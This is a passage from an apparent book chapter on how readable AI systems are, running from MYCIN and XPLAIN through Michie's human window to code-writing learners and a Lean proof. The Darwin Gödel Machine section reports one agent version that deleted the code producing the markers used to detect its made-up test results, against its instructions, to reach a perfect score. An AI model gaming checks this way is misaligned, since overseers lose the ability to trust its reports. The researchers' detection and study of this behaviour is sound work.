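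The need for lengthy computation produces opacity of behaviour, which lasts until someone runs the program on the input in question. Superior skill also produces opacity of behaviour for people who have no copy to run, though they can often still predict the outcome. Superior skill adds opacity of justification when the reasons for an action depend on facts that people don't know or are too long for them to follow. Neither lengthy computation nor superior skill produces opacity of mechanism. Conway, the builders of Deep Blue and the programmers who made the chess tables could say exactly how their systems worked because they had written the rules in a form that people can read, whereas Pomerleau's network stored what it had learned as thousands of numbers.

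## What expert systems showed about readable rules

If a program is opaque because it stores its knowledge as thousands of numbers, writing that knowledge down as rules in plain language should help. Many AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s took this approach when they built *expert systems*, programs that reason with if-then rules obtained from human experts. Like Deep Blue, most of these programs relied little or not at all on learning, because people wrote the rules.

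The best-known expert system was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford began in the early 1970s. It advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked outside specialists to judge prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had written them. The judges rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65 per cent of the time, more often than those of any of the five faculty specialists in the comparison.

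### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify the organism behind an infection, it gathered every rule with a conclusion about the organism and tried them one by one. If a rule had a condition that had not yet been established, establishing whether it held became a new goal, often with rules of its own. The chain eventually ended in a question to the doctor. Because the search was exhaustive, trying a rule that applied only to bacterial meningitis sent the program through all its rules about types of meningitis, including the viral and fungal ones.

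Few medical rules hold without exception, so each conclusion had a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If a rule's conditions were themselves uncertain, the program multiplied the two numbers. Conditions with a certainty of 0.8 and a rule worth 0.9 gave a conclusion worth 0.72. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the second closed part of the gap that the first had left. Two rules worth 0.7 each gave

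0.7 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91.

During a consultation, the program kept a tree of its goals. Under each goal it recorded which rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. If a doctor answered a question with WHY, the program moved one step up the tree and showed the rule that needed the answer and the goal that rule served. If the doctor typed HOW, it moved down the tree and showed what had established a fact, which was sometimes the doctor's own answer to an earlier question, such as question 11.

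*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program put its rules into English. The program's builders had made all the rules out of about 60 standard parts and had written a template for each part, so the program could print any rule, even a new one, without anyone preparing an explanation for it. The printed text always accurately described the rules the program had used, unlike the false account that a language model may give of how it added two numbers.

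*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. The program's 23rd question was whether Smith was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and the program printed Rule 343: a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The doctor typed WHY again and got Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids (steroid drugs that suppress the immune system).

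In response to a third WHY, the program displayed Rule 543, the steroids rule. It applies if the infection is meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It then lists several bacteria as possible causes, with *E. coli* ranked highest at a certainty of 0.4. The program showed the first three conditions as already established and the fourth as the one it was trying to determine.

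The doctor then answered no to the original question. The program inferred from Rules 343 and 395 that Smith was not on steroids, so it never had to ask, and Rule 543 failed. The original question had been puzzling, but the doctor had found its purpose by typing a single word three times.

### What the rules left out

The doctor still does not know why steroids should point to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*, can cause an infection. MYCIN contained none of this, so asking WHY again would only have taken the doctor up to the next goal.

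Clancey ran into this gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, saving the child matters more than preventing black teeth. A student who has learned only the rule can't work out when to make that exception.

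Knowing the reasons behind rules also helps people notice when the rules no longer fit the world. People normally caught the fungus *Coccidioides* by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley. One year, unusual winds carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it infected patients who had not been to the valley. Doctors could explain these cases because they knew how the disease spreads, but MYCIN had no way to do so because its rules linked the disease to where the patient had been.

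Other gaps concerned the order in which MYCIN did things. One rule links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis. It first checks that the patient is over 17, which stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. The rule's author had an obvious reason for that order, but the program stored the two conditions as items in a list, without the reason.

Sometimes the order of MYCIN's questions had no medical reason behind it. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had typed the rules in. It looked into alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. In one consultation it asked in quick succession about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, infections caught in hospital, a swollen throat, ear infections, removal of the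 spleen, and burns. A student who looked for a diagnostic plan in this sequence would not have found one.

MYCIN had a higher-level plan. It established that there was an infection, then that the infection was meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then looked for the particular bacterium. But nobody had written this plan down explicitly, and it existed only in the order of the conditions in many separate rules. Clancey had to draw diagrams of the whole rule base to recover it. The program also did not contain the statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

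These problems mainly made the system's justification opaque. The designers could read every rule, trace every step, and run the program to find out what it would do in any given case. The missing plan also made the mechanism partly opaque, since someone can follow a long procedure line by line without seeing how it is organised.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. *Support* is whatever makes a rule correct, such as the fact that steroids weaken immunity. *Strategy* is a plan for deciding what to look into next, such as asking early about anything that widens the range of possible causes. *Structure* is the set of categories that connects such a plan to the medical facts. For example, it lists steroid treatment among the conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and *E. coli* among the unusual causes of bacterial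 meningitis. A program that recorded all three could explain that it was asking about steroids because weakened defences make the unusual causes worth considering.

Some rules need more support than others. It is common knowledge that a male patient is not pregnant, and some rules merely apply a definition. Rules about causes need the most explanation, and it is hard to know where to stop. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go from teeth to bone, to how the drug binds, and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as why a child might not want black teeth.

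A more general statement can also explain a rule. One of MYCIN's rules links a low white blood cell count to the same three bacteria as the steroids rule. White cells fight infection, so a patient with few of them is another example of a compromised host. Without that explanation, the link looks arbitrary. A rule about the level of protein in the spinal fluid looks even more arbitrary, with five ranges and several certainty factors for each. An expert summarized it by saying that low protein suggests a virus, while high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. This summary is less detailed than the rule but much easier to remember.

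An explanation can be easy to remember and still be false. Medical students used to learn that a low glucose level in spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because the bacteria "eat" the glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but it remained a good way to remember the sign.

The experts who supplied the rules could not always fill the gaps, because the justification was sometimes missing before anyone wrote a program. Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct. Others gave reasons so slowly and hesitantly that they clearly did not use those reasons when treating patients. He concluded that experts skip the reasoning behind a rule because it hardly ever changes from one case to the next, and that some may never have learned it.

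NEOMYCIN was an attempt to rebuild MYCIN with its hidden knowledge written out. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) report that 40 pairs of MYCIN's rules repeated one principle for weighing circumstantial evidence against laboratory results without ever stating it. NEOMYCIN put the diagnostic strategy in a separate set of general rules that do not mention any particular disease. For instance, if two possible diagnoses differ in some respect, one of these rules makes the program ask a question that would distinguish them.

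In preliminary trials, NEOMYCIN reached results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, though the system was small. The work took many hours of discussion with the people who wrote the original rules. It also left some decisions unexplained at the new level of general rules, because in some cases the designers had no theory of why those rules should run in the order they did.

### A program that kept the reasons for its own design

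The computer scientist William Swartout tried to save the reasons behind a program while it was being written, instead of recovering them from the finished program. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from MIT. Digitalis is a heart drug, and an effective dose is not far below a poisonous one.

The old adviser generated explanations by translating its own code into English. When it asked for a patient's calcium level and the doctor typed "why?", it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step in this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Its account of how it had dealt with a thyroid condition was mostly internal bookkeeping. The account included setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 but never plainly stated that the dose would be lowered.

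Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares such a program to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer needed the medical reasons to write the code, but the code runs perfectly well without them. His own system, XPLAIN, therefore had a computer do the programming and keep notes. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes the process in detail:

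1. People supply a *domain model*, which contains facts about causes. Too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood have the same effect.
2. People also supply *domain principles*, which are general methods for getting things done. One of them applies to any drug. If a medical finding can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug, the program should lower the dose for patients with that finding.
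3. An automatic programmer called the Writer starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches "anticipate toxicity", it selects this principle and searches the domain model for findings that fit. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so it writes an instruction for each.
4. The Writer then works out what should happen to a patient who has both. It checks that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up. If so, two reductions are appropriate. It makes them by multiplying the dose by a number below 1, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.
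5. It continues until only basic operations such as multiplication are left. These make up the working adviser. The Writer also leaves behind a tree of goals, which records the principle and the facts behind each step.

When a doctor asks "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in this tree. It prints the goal above that step, then the reasoning from the principle with the actual drug and finding filled in, and then the step. A doctor who asks why the program needs the potassium level learns that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to ventricular fibrillation by the same route, so the program gives less digitalis if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter explanation that notes the similarity to potassium. Labels on the bookkeeping steps keep them out of explanations meant for doctors.

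This is an improvement because the justification comes from the same facts that produced the code. A programmer could have attached a paragraph about potassium to the old adviser, but a later change to the code might have made the paragraph false without anyone noticing. XPLAIN's justifications can still be wrong if the domain model is wrong, and the error will then affect the adviser's treatment advice too.

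The evidence that XPLAIN's explanations were better is rather weak. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows use the old adviser and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some wanted to know the reasons for its advice, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.) This showed that users wanted justifications, but the trials were informal and tested the old program. For XPLAIN, he gives examples of explanations that readers can compare with the old ones. The difference is striking, but nobody measured whether doctors understood the new adviser better or caught more of its mistakes. XPLAIN had also written only part of the adviser, and it could not explain some of the Writer's own checks, including the one for whether effects add together.

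Better evidence came from an error that the method exposed. The old adviser treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. When Swartout tried to derive this step, myxedema failed the check on adding up effects. He then found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. The adviser should have accounted for this in a different part of the calculation. The code was readable, but the mistake was found only when Swartout had to justify the step.

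Swartout also considered whether a system could take any finished program and work out the reasons behind it, but he thought this would be harder. Such a system would need much the same medical knowledge as the Writer, and it would also have to guess which reasoning produced the code, because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same code. Once people had assembled the knowledge, he argued, they might as well use it to write the program.

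### Six thousand readable rules

Unlike MYCIN and the digitalis adviser, XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used in its business, was too large for even a determined person to study alone. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes an early version. It took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out whether the order had to change for the machine to function, and drew diagrams of how the parts should fit together. XCON began with about 750 rules. By 1986, according to the university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent.

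After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Digital had to keep updating the rules because its products kept changing. Looking back, Wright (1993) describes the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback to emerge once the system was in use.

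Any engineer at Digital could read one of these rules, but the rules affected one another. A new rule might apply in a situation that an old one used to handle, or upset a sequence of events that earlier authors relied on but never wrote down. To be sure a change was safe, an engineer would have needed to keep a large part of the collection in mind. This put the collection well outside what the AI researcher Donald Michie called the human window, the range of programs small enough to remember and quick enough to work through. XCON's behaviour therefore became opaque in a way. Its maintainers could run it on any order, but they found it hard to predict what a change to the rules would do.

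Digital responded by developing a rule language, RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). RIME required rule writers to separate jobs that XCON's rules had mixed together, such as proposing a next step, choosing between proposals and carrying one out. NEOMYCIN did something similar for medical diagnosis.

It is harder to say whether RIME worked. When Soloway and colleagues assessed it, Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, so they could judge only RIME's potential to make maintenance easier. Their paper is evidence that Digital found the problem serious enough to justify a rewrite, but not that engineers made changes faster or with fewer mistakes after years of using the new system.

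### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after his study of MYCIN's rules, Clancey (1993) still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound. But in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he changed his mind about what a justification is. In 1983 he had treated it as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now called it a *design rationale*, which explains why people changed an earlier version in light of how it had worked in practice. He added that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change.

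This may go too far if it means that justifications are never simply true or false. Tetracycline accumulates in growing bone regardless of anyone's purposes. But the rule also depends on someone deciding how much stained teeth matter and at what age the risk is small enough. (Clancey gives the age limit as eight in 1983 and seven in 1993.) A design rationale can record such decisions, which chemistry alone cannot supply.

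Clancey had also come to doubt that transparency is a property of a notation. Borrowing an idea from the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, he described a "glass box" as a relation between a design and the practices of the people who use it. When he joined the MYCIN project in 1975, for example, he knew what every word of the tetracycline rule meant but could not see why the rule was correct. A specialist could have supplied the missing steps from memory.

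He regretted thinking of the rules as knowledge that passed from experts through programmers to users, as priests hand down commandments. If he could start again, he would give MYCIN to medical students before building any tutor. He would show them cases it handled well, then challenge them to find cases it could not handle and explain why.

### What carries over to systems that learn

MYCIN lacked justifications because it could do its job without them, and most learned programs lack them for the same reason. A learning procedure that adjusts a program only to improve its results doesn't need to store reasons. Pomerleau's steering network became more accurate by relying on grass, but its training didn't require it to record that this would work only where there was grass. Even if a learner wrote its results as rules in perfect English, those rules could be as poorly justified as MYCIN's.

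The lesson about keeping records applies only partly to neural networks. Designers can save the training data, the learning procedure and a series of checkpoints, and these can show where a behaviour came from. But each step in XPLAIN's record cites a medical fact and a principle, whereas every step in ordinary training has the same explanation, that the change reduced the error on some examples. That may explain a weight's present value, but it gives no reason to think the resulting behaviour is right.

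Swartout also proposed keeping old versions of a program with notes on what had changed and why, an idea that may suit learning systems better. A doctor who returned to the digitalis adviser after a long absence could then find out why it now recommended a different dose for the same patient. People who rely on a system that keeps learning need such explanations at least as much, although someone would first have to find out what had changed.

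MYCIN's WHY command does not carry over to a neural network. It worked because people had chosen and named every concept in the program, so "corticosteroids" in a rule meant what it means to a doctor. Nobody has named the units of a trained network. There are also no rule authors to interview, as there were when Clancey's team analyzed MYCIN. Their absence matters a little less than it seems to, because the doctors often could not justify their own rules.

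XCON's difficulties are likely to be worse in a system that learns, because a learning procedure can make changes much faster than Digital's engineers could. Translating each change into a readable rule would not help much if there were thousands of changes a day.

The contest that Clancey wished he had held would work with almost any system, since people can look for cases that defeat a program without understanding how it works. Explaining the failures is much easier if the program's knowledge is in words. Some learning systems do put what they learn into words or readable rules, so their designers can at least start by reading it, as MYCIN's designers could.

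## Learners that write down what they learn

Writing knowledge down in a readable form does not guarantee that people will understand it. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a computer work out the best move for both sides in every chess position with a king and queen against a king and rook. The resulting table had about four million entries and was a forerunner of the seven-piece tables that baffle grandmasters today. The side with the queen can win from nearly all of these positions, and chess masters can normally win them against any human defender.

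At a conference in Toronto that year, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen's side against Thompson's table and failed to win however often they tried. Donald Michie's account of the episode appears in a paper by van Emden and Vellino, *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The two masters asked for the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson had none to give, because the table held only positions and moves. The American champion Walter Browne also failed at his first attempt, but after a few weeks of study he won with no moves to spare. A strong player could therefore learn from the table, but he had to work out the ideas himself.

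### The human window

Michie thought that a person can follow a program at work only if they can see why its steps make sense and can carry them out themselves. Thompson's table meets only the second condition. Someone could print it and look up the right move as in a telephone directory, but the entries don't include reasons. A program that has only the rules of chess and tries every line of play to the end meets only the first condition. Anyone can check that it is correct, but a person who tried to carry it out would lose track after a few moves.

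Other programs store more than the rules and calculate more than a table does. One kind sorts positions into classes and gives a move for each class. Another divides the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and searches only as far as the end of the current stage. People can both understand and carry out some of these programs, which fall in what Michie called the *human window*.

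Michie cared about this for practical reasons. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a mill that rolls hot slabs into sheet, and kept operators there to override it. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was doing better than they could have, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls, according to *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983).

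### Keeping learned rules short

Alen Shapiro wrote that thesis at Edinburgh, with Michie's encouragement, to find out whether a learning program could be made to produce rules inside the window. He started from ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Shapiro's toy example is a tree for deciding whether to use an umbrella. The first question is about the weather. If it is wet, the next question is whether the person is sheltered, and if not, whether they are already soaked. The verdict is to use the umbrella only in wet weather, when the person is neither sheltered nor soaked. ID3 builds this tree from a list of cases, each recording the weather, whether the person is sheltered, whether they are soaked, and the correct decision.

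ID3 could also learn large chess problems perfectly, but it produced trees that people could not follow. Shapiro's remedy, *structured induction*, was to break up the problem before any learning took place. In his hardest test, White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and rook, and the program must decide whether White, who is to move, can win. There are 209,718 legal positions. The method works like this:

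1. A chess expert lists the features that would settle the question, such as whether White can safely capture the rook.
2. If a feature is simple enough, a programmer writes code to detect it. Otherwise it becomes a smaller question with its own list of features.
3. For each question, the expert supplies example positions with the right answers, and ID3 learns a small tree. When the tree gets a position wrong, the expert adds that position to the examples and ID3 tries again.
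4. The finished tree then serves as a single feature in the tree above it.

This produced nine small trees on four levels, which together classified every position correctly. Shapiro knew of no book that gave rules for this ending, and the masters he consulted did not believe anyone could write them.

The expert still had a lot to do. Clancey had found that doctors often could not justify their own rules, and Shapiro thought experts were poor at describing how they reason but good at choosing examples for an apprentice. So Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, responded to the program's latest mistakes with positions that each illustrated one point. Sometimes two positions agreed on every listed feature but had different answers. The program reported this as a clash, which meant that either the expert had made a mistake or the list lacked a feature. If a feature was missing, the expert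 had to think of one.

So the trees were readable mostly because people had chosen the questions and named the features. ID3 only had to build short trees connecting ideas that a chess player already had. Pomerleau could not have given his steering program a similar list of features, because he did not know which features of the picture mattered.

Some learners of this kind have discovered things that no one knew before. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes several, including Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules for interpreting the output of a chemical instrument, and Adam, a robotic system that studied the genes of yeast. Adam represented its competing hypotheses as statements in logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific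 knowledge on its own. Its designers did not know in advance what it would find, but they could read every hypothesis it considered.

### Does reading the rules help anyone?

In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A *weak* learner gets better at its task as it receives more data. A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An *ultra-strong* learner must also explain what it has learned well enough that people who study the explanation do the task better than people who taught themselves from examples. Showing that a learner is ultra-strong therefore requires an experiment on people. Pomerleau's steering network is a weak learner, and Shapiro's tree learner is a strong one.

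Researchers measure the effect on problems that nobody in the experiment has seen before:

effect = (average score after studying the explanation) − (average score after studying examples alone).

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues reported the first positive result. Their program learned a definition in logic of a relation between made-up chemical substances. People could not work out the relation from the examples alone, but when they were given the machine's definition, they applied it correctly. In a companion experiment, complicated definitions were harder to understand, as were definitions in which concepts invented by the machine had meaningless names.

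Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that explanations can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, so that players could not rely on what they already knew, and asked them to choose between two highlighted moves. Some players had studied explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

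One of those rules is for winning in two moves. The player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, where a *pair* is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. It is easy to see why this works, because the opponent can block only one of the pairs. An earlier program that lacked the concept of a pair had learned an equally correct rule, which is to find a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor stop the player from winning on the next turn. This rule is also easy to understand, but applying it requires imagining every possible reply.

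Ai and colleagues therefore proposed a *cognitive window*, which limits both how complex a set of rules can be and how much a person must keep in mind while applying it. These limits are close to Michie's two conditions, but researchers can calculate them. Compared with people who taught themselves, people who received rules within both limits did significantly better, and people who received rules outside the window did significantly worse, even though the rules were correct.

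People had written the templates for these explanations by hand, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to have language models do it instead. The task was to find the one faulty component in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test splits the possible locations of the fault in half. If it splits them into fractions p and 1 − p, the information it gives is

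H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible locations, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. A program learned the strategy of splitting the possibilities evenly, in the form of five short pieces of logic. Two language models put these into plain English, and a third combined the results into an explanation. Three language models then graded the explanations.

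The researchers analysed the results of 144 people. Forty taught themselves, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. Everyone then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first question, the experts' explanations seemed to help a lot, but the researchers found this by looking through subgroups afterwards, so another trial is needed to confirm it.

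The model judges had preferred the language models' explanations to the hand-made templates that had worked on real people in earlier studies. They also gave high marks to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit and were wrong, and the researchers had to remove these. The models dated from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a high rating from another model evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will learn anything from an explanation.

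### New abilities stored as code

Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes programs and the software around it keeps the ones that work. In most of these systems the model's weights stay fixed, so each new ability is ordinary code that a programmer can read.

*Voyager* (Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early example that played the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 set itself a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a short function to do it. The software ran the function in the game and returned any errors to GPT-4 so it could try again. It added working functions to a library of skills that later functions could call. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents, and without the library its progress levelled off. People could read every skill in the library, but much of the system's ability came from GPT-4. When the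 weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the code instead, the system found fewer than a fifth as many items.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described later that year, searched for new mathematics. People wrote a way to score results and a program with one short function left to fill in. The system repeatedly gave a language model a few of the best functions so far, and the model wrote new ones.

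One of FunSearch's problems resembles the card game Set, which has 81 cards that differ in four features with three values each. Players look for three cards that are either all the same or all different in every feature. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. A version with eight features would have 6,561 cards, and the largest collection without a trio that mathematicians knew of had 496. FunSearch wrote a function that builds one of 512. On a related problem, the researchers read FunSearch's best code, noticed a symmetry they had not known about, and used it to get a better result. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, one of the team, said of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something." This is roughly what Michie required of an ultra-strong learner, although there was no control group to measure how much the programs helped.

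AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs instead of a single function. One of its products helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a job. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. The learned program gives the machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and prefers high scores. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal and to more if they are not. A machine on which the job needs half of each therefore scores −3, while one on which it needs half the processing power but only a tenth of the memory scores −5.8. The program tries to use up both resources evenly, which makes sense because a machine with spare memory but no processing power can't run anything. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

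On average this rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Nobody at Google wrote it, but anyone who remembers school algebra can see what it does. Its aim of balance is clearly reasonable, but the only support for giving all four terms equal weight is that the rule did well in tests.

Readable code can still produce a result that is hard to understand. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It improved a search program, which then found the new method as a long list of coefficients. Anyone can multiply out the list to confirm that the method works, but the list doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

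The Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming agent that edits its own Python code, tries each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. It uses tests where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need proofs. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements were easy to read and were like those a sensible engineer would suggest, such as viewing only part of a long file, or writing several solutions and picking the best.

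In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from making up the results of tests it had never run. Their software detected made-up results using special markers in the agent's records. One version achieved a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, although its instructions told it not to. The researchers caught this because they could read the change.

Two successors appeared in 2026. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, lets the system rewrite the part that decides how to make changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had kept fixed. The agents gave themselves a memory of earlier attempts, for example, and such improvements carried over to other kinds of task. All these changes are still made in code. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, goes back to changing weights, by training the model further on the single problem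 it is trying to solve. It slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's answer to a problem of Paul Erdős and wrote graphics-chip code that ran up to twice as fast as earlier efforts. People can read the winning program, but much of what the model learned while finding it is in weights they can't read.

### A proof that computers checked in a day

The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude is the largest example so far of an AI system writing down what it has found. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release, on four grounds:

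- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already examined it carefully.
- The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the files prove is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, and two of these come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

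None of this required anyone to follow the argument. One of the independent checkers took less than half an hour to check the whole proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

Understanding the proof is much slower work. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had yet put into Lean. The volunteers tried to shrink the proof by automatically deleting whatever the theorem did not use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

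Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Jay estimates that, at the rate of Alpöge's attempt at a written version, it would come to fewer than 1,300 pages instead of 250,000. The other edition, meant for people to read, has about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide to the files. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition proves the same theorems and passed every check by the following day.

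Mathematicians have also begun to map the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. The hard part is an estimate showing that a certain weighted count of primes never gets too large over some very long stretches of numbers. The hypothesis then follows by well-understood methods. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of several AI models. Its 265-page second draft derived the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduced that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proved outright. So within days people could follow the last part of the argument, but the part with most of the new ideas was still largely unexplained.

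Several mathematicians have drawn the same distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. On the day of the release, Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that extracting the ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would accept the proof before anyone understood it. Alpöge, who guided much of the work, says he still has to understand it properly.

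A readable account written afterwards may not match the proof it explains. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about another AI-generated result, on the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had released both as a written proof and in Lean. They showed that the two did not correspond, so the computer's check of the Lean version did not verify the written one. A guide to the Riemann proof could have the same fault, and a reader who found it convincing might never notice.

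### What readability costs

Readable systems sometimes perform worse than opaque ones, though many people assume they always must. Deep Blue judged chess positions by features that its builders could name, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, did the same for many years. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games against the old one as it lost. In 2024 they removed the hand-written rules for judging positions. Nobody has produced a readable program that comes close to a neural network at recognising objects in photographs or translating between languages.

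When data already comes as named quantities, a model that people can read may lose little or no accuracy. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, such as age, plus a few terms for pairs of factors, and a doctor can look at every one. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, the model assigned a higher risk to the one who died 85.7 per cent of the time. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read, did so 84.6 per cent of the time.

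The doctors could also see that the model had learned a dangerous rule, which gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk of death. Their risk was lower in the data, but only because the hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. In the 1990s an earlier team had found the same rule in a readable model. They decided not to use their neural network on patients, although it was their most accurate model, because they could not tell what similar rules it contained. Accuracy on past cases would not have revealed the problem, so comparing models by accuracy alone understates the value of readability.

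Google's engineers considered training a neural network to assign jobs in the data centres, but they reported preferring AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

Van Emden and Vellino go further and argue that concepts can save money. Memory and computing power both cost money, so they expect the cheapest chess program to use some of each rather than rely entirely on one, as programs with human-like concepts do. But they admit that for the queen-and-rook ending the argument works only in an imaginary market, because even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole table. A program can also balance memory and calculation without containing any concepts. For example, a compressed version of Thompson's table takes less memory and more calculation than the original, but it is even harder to read.

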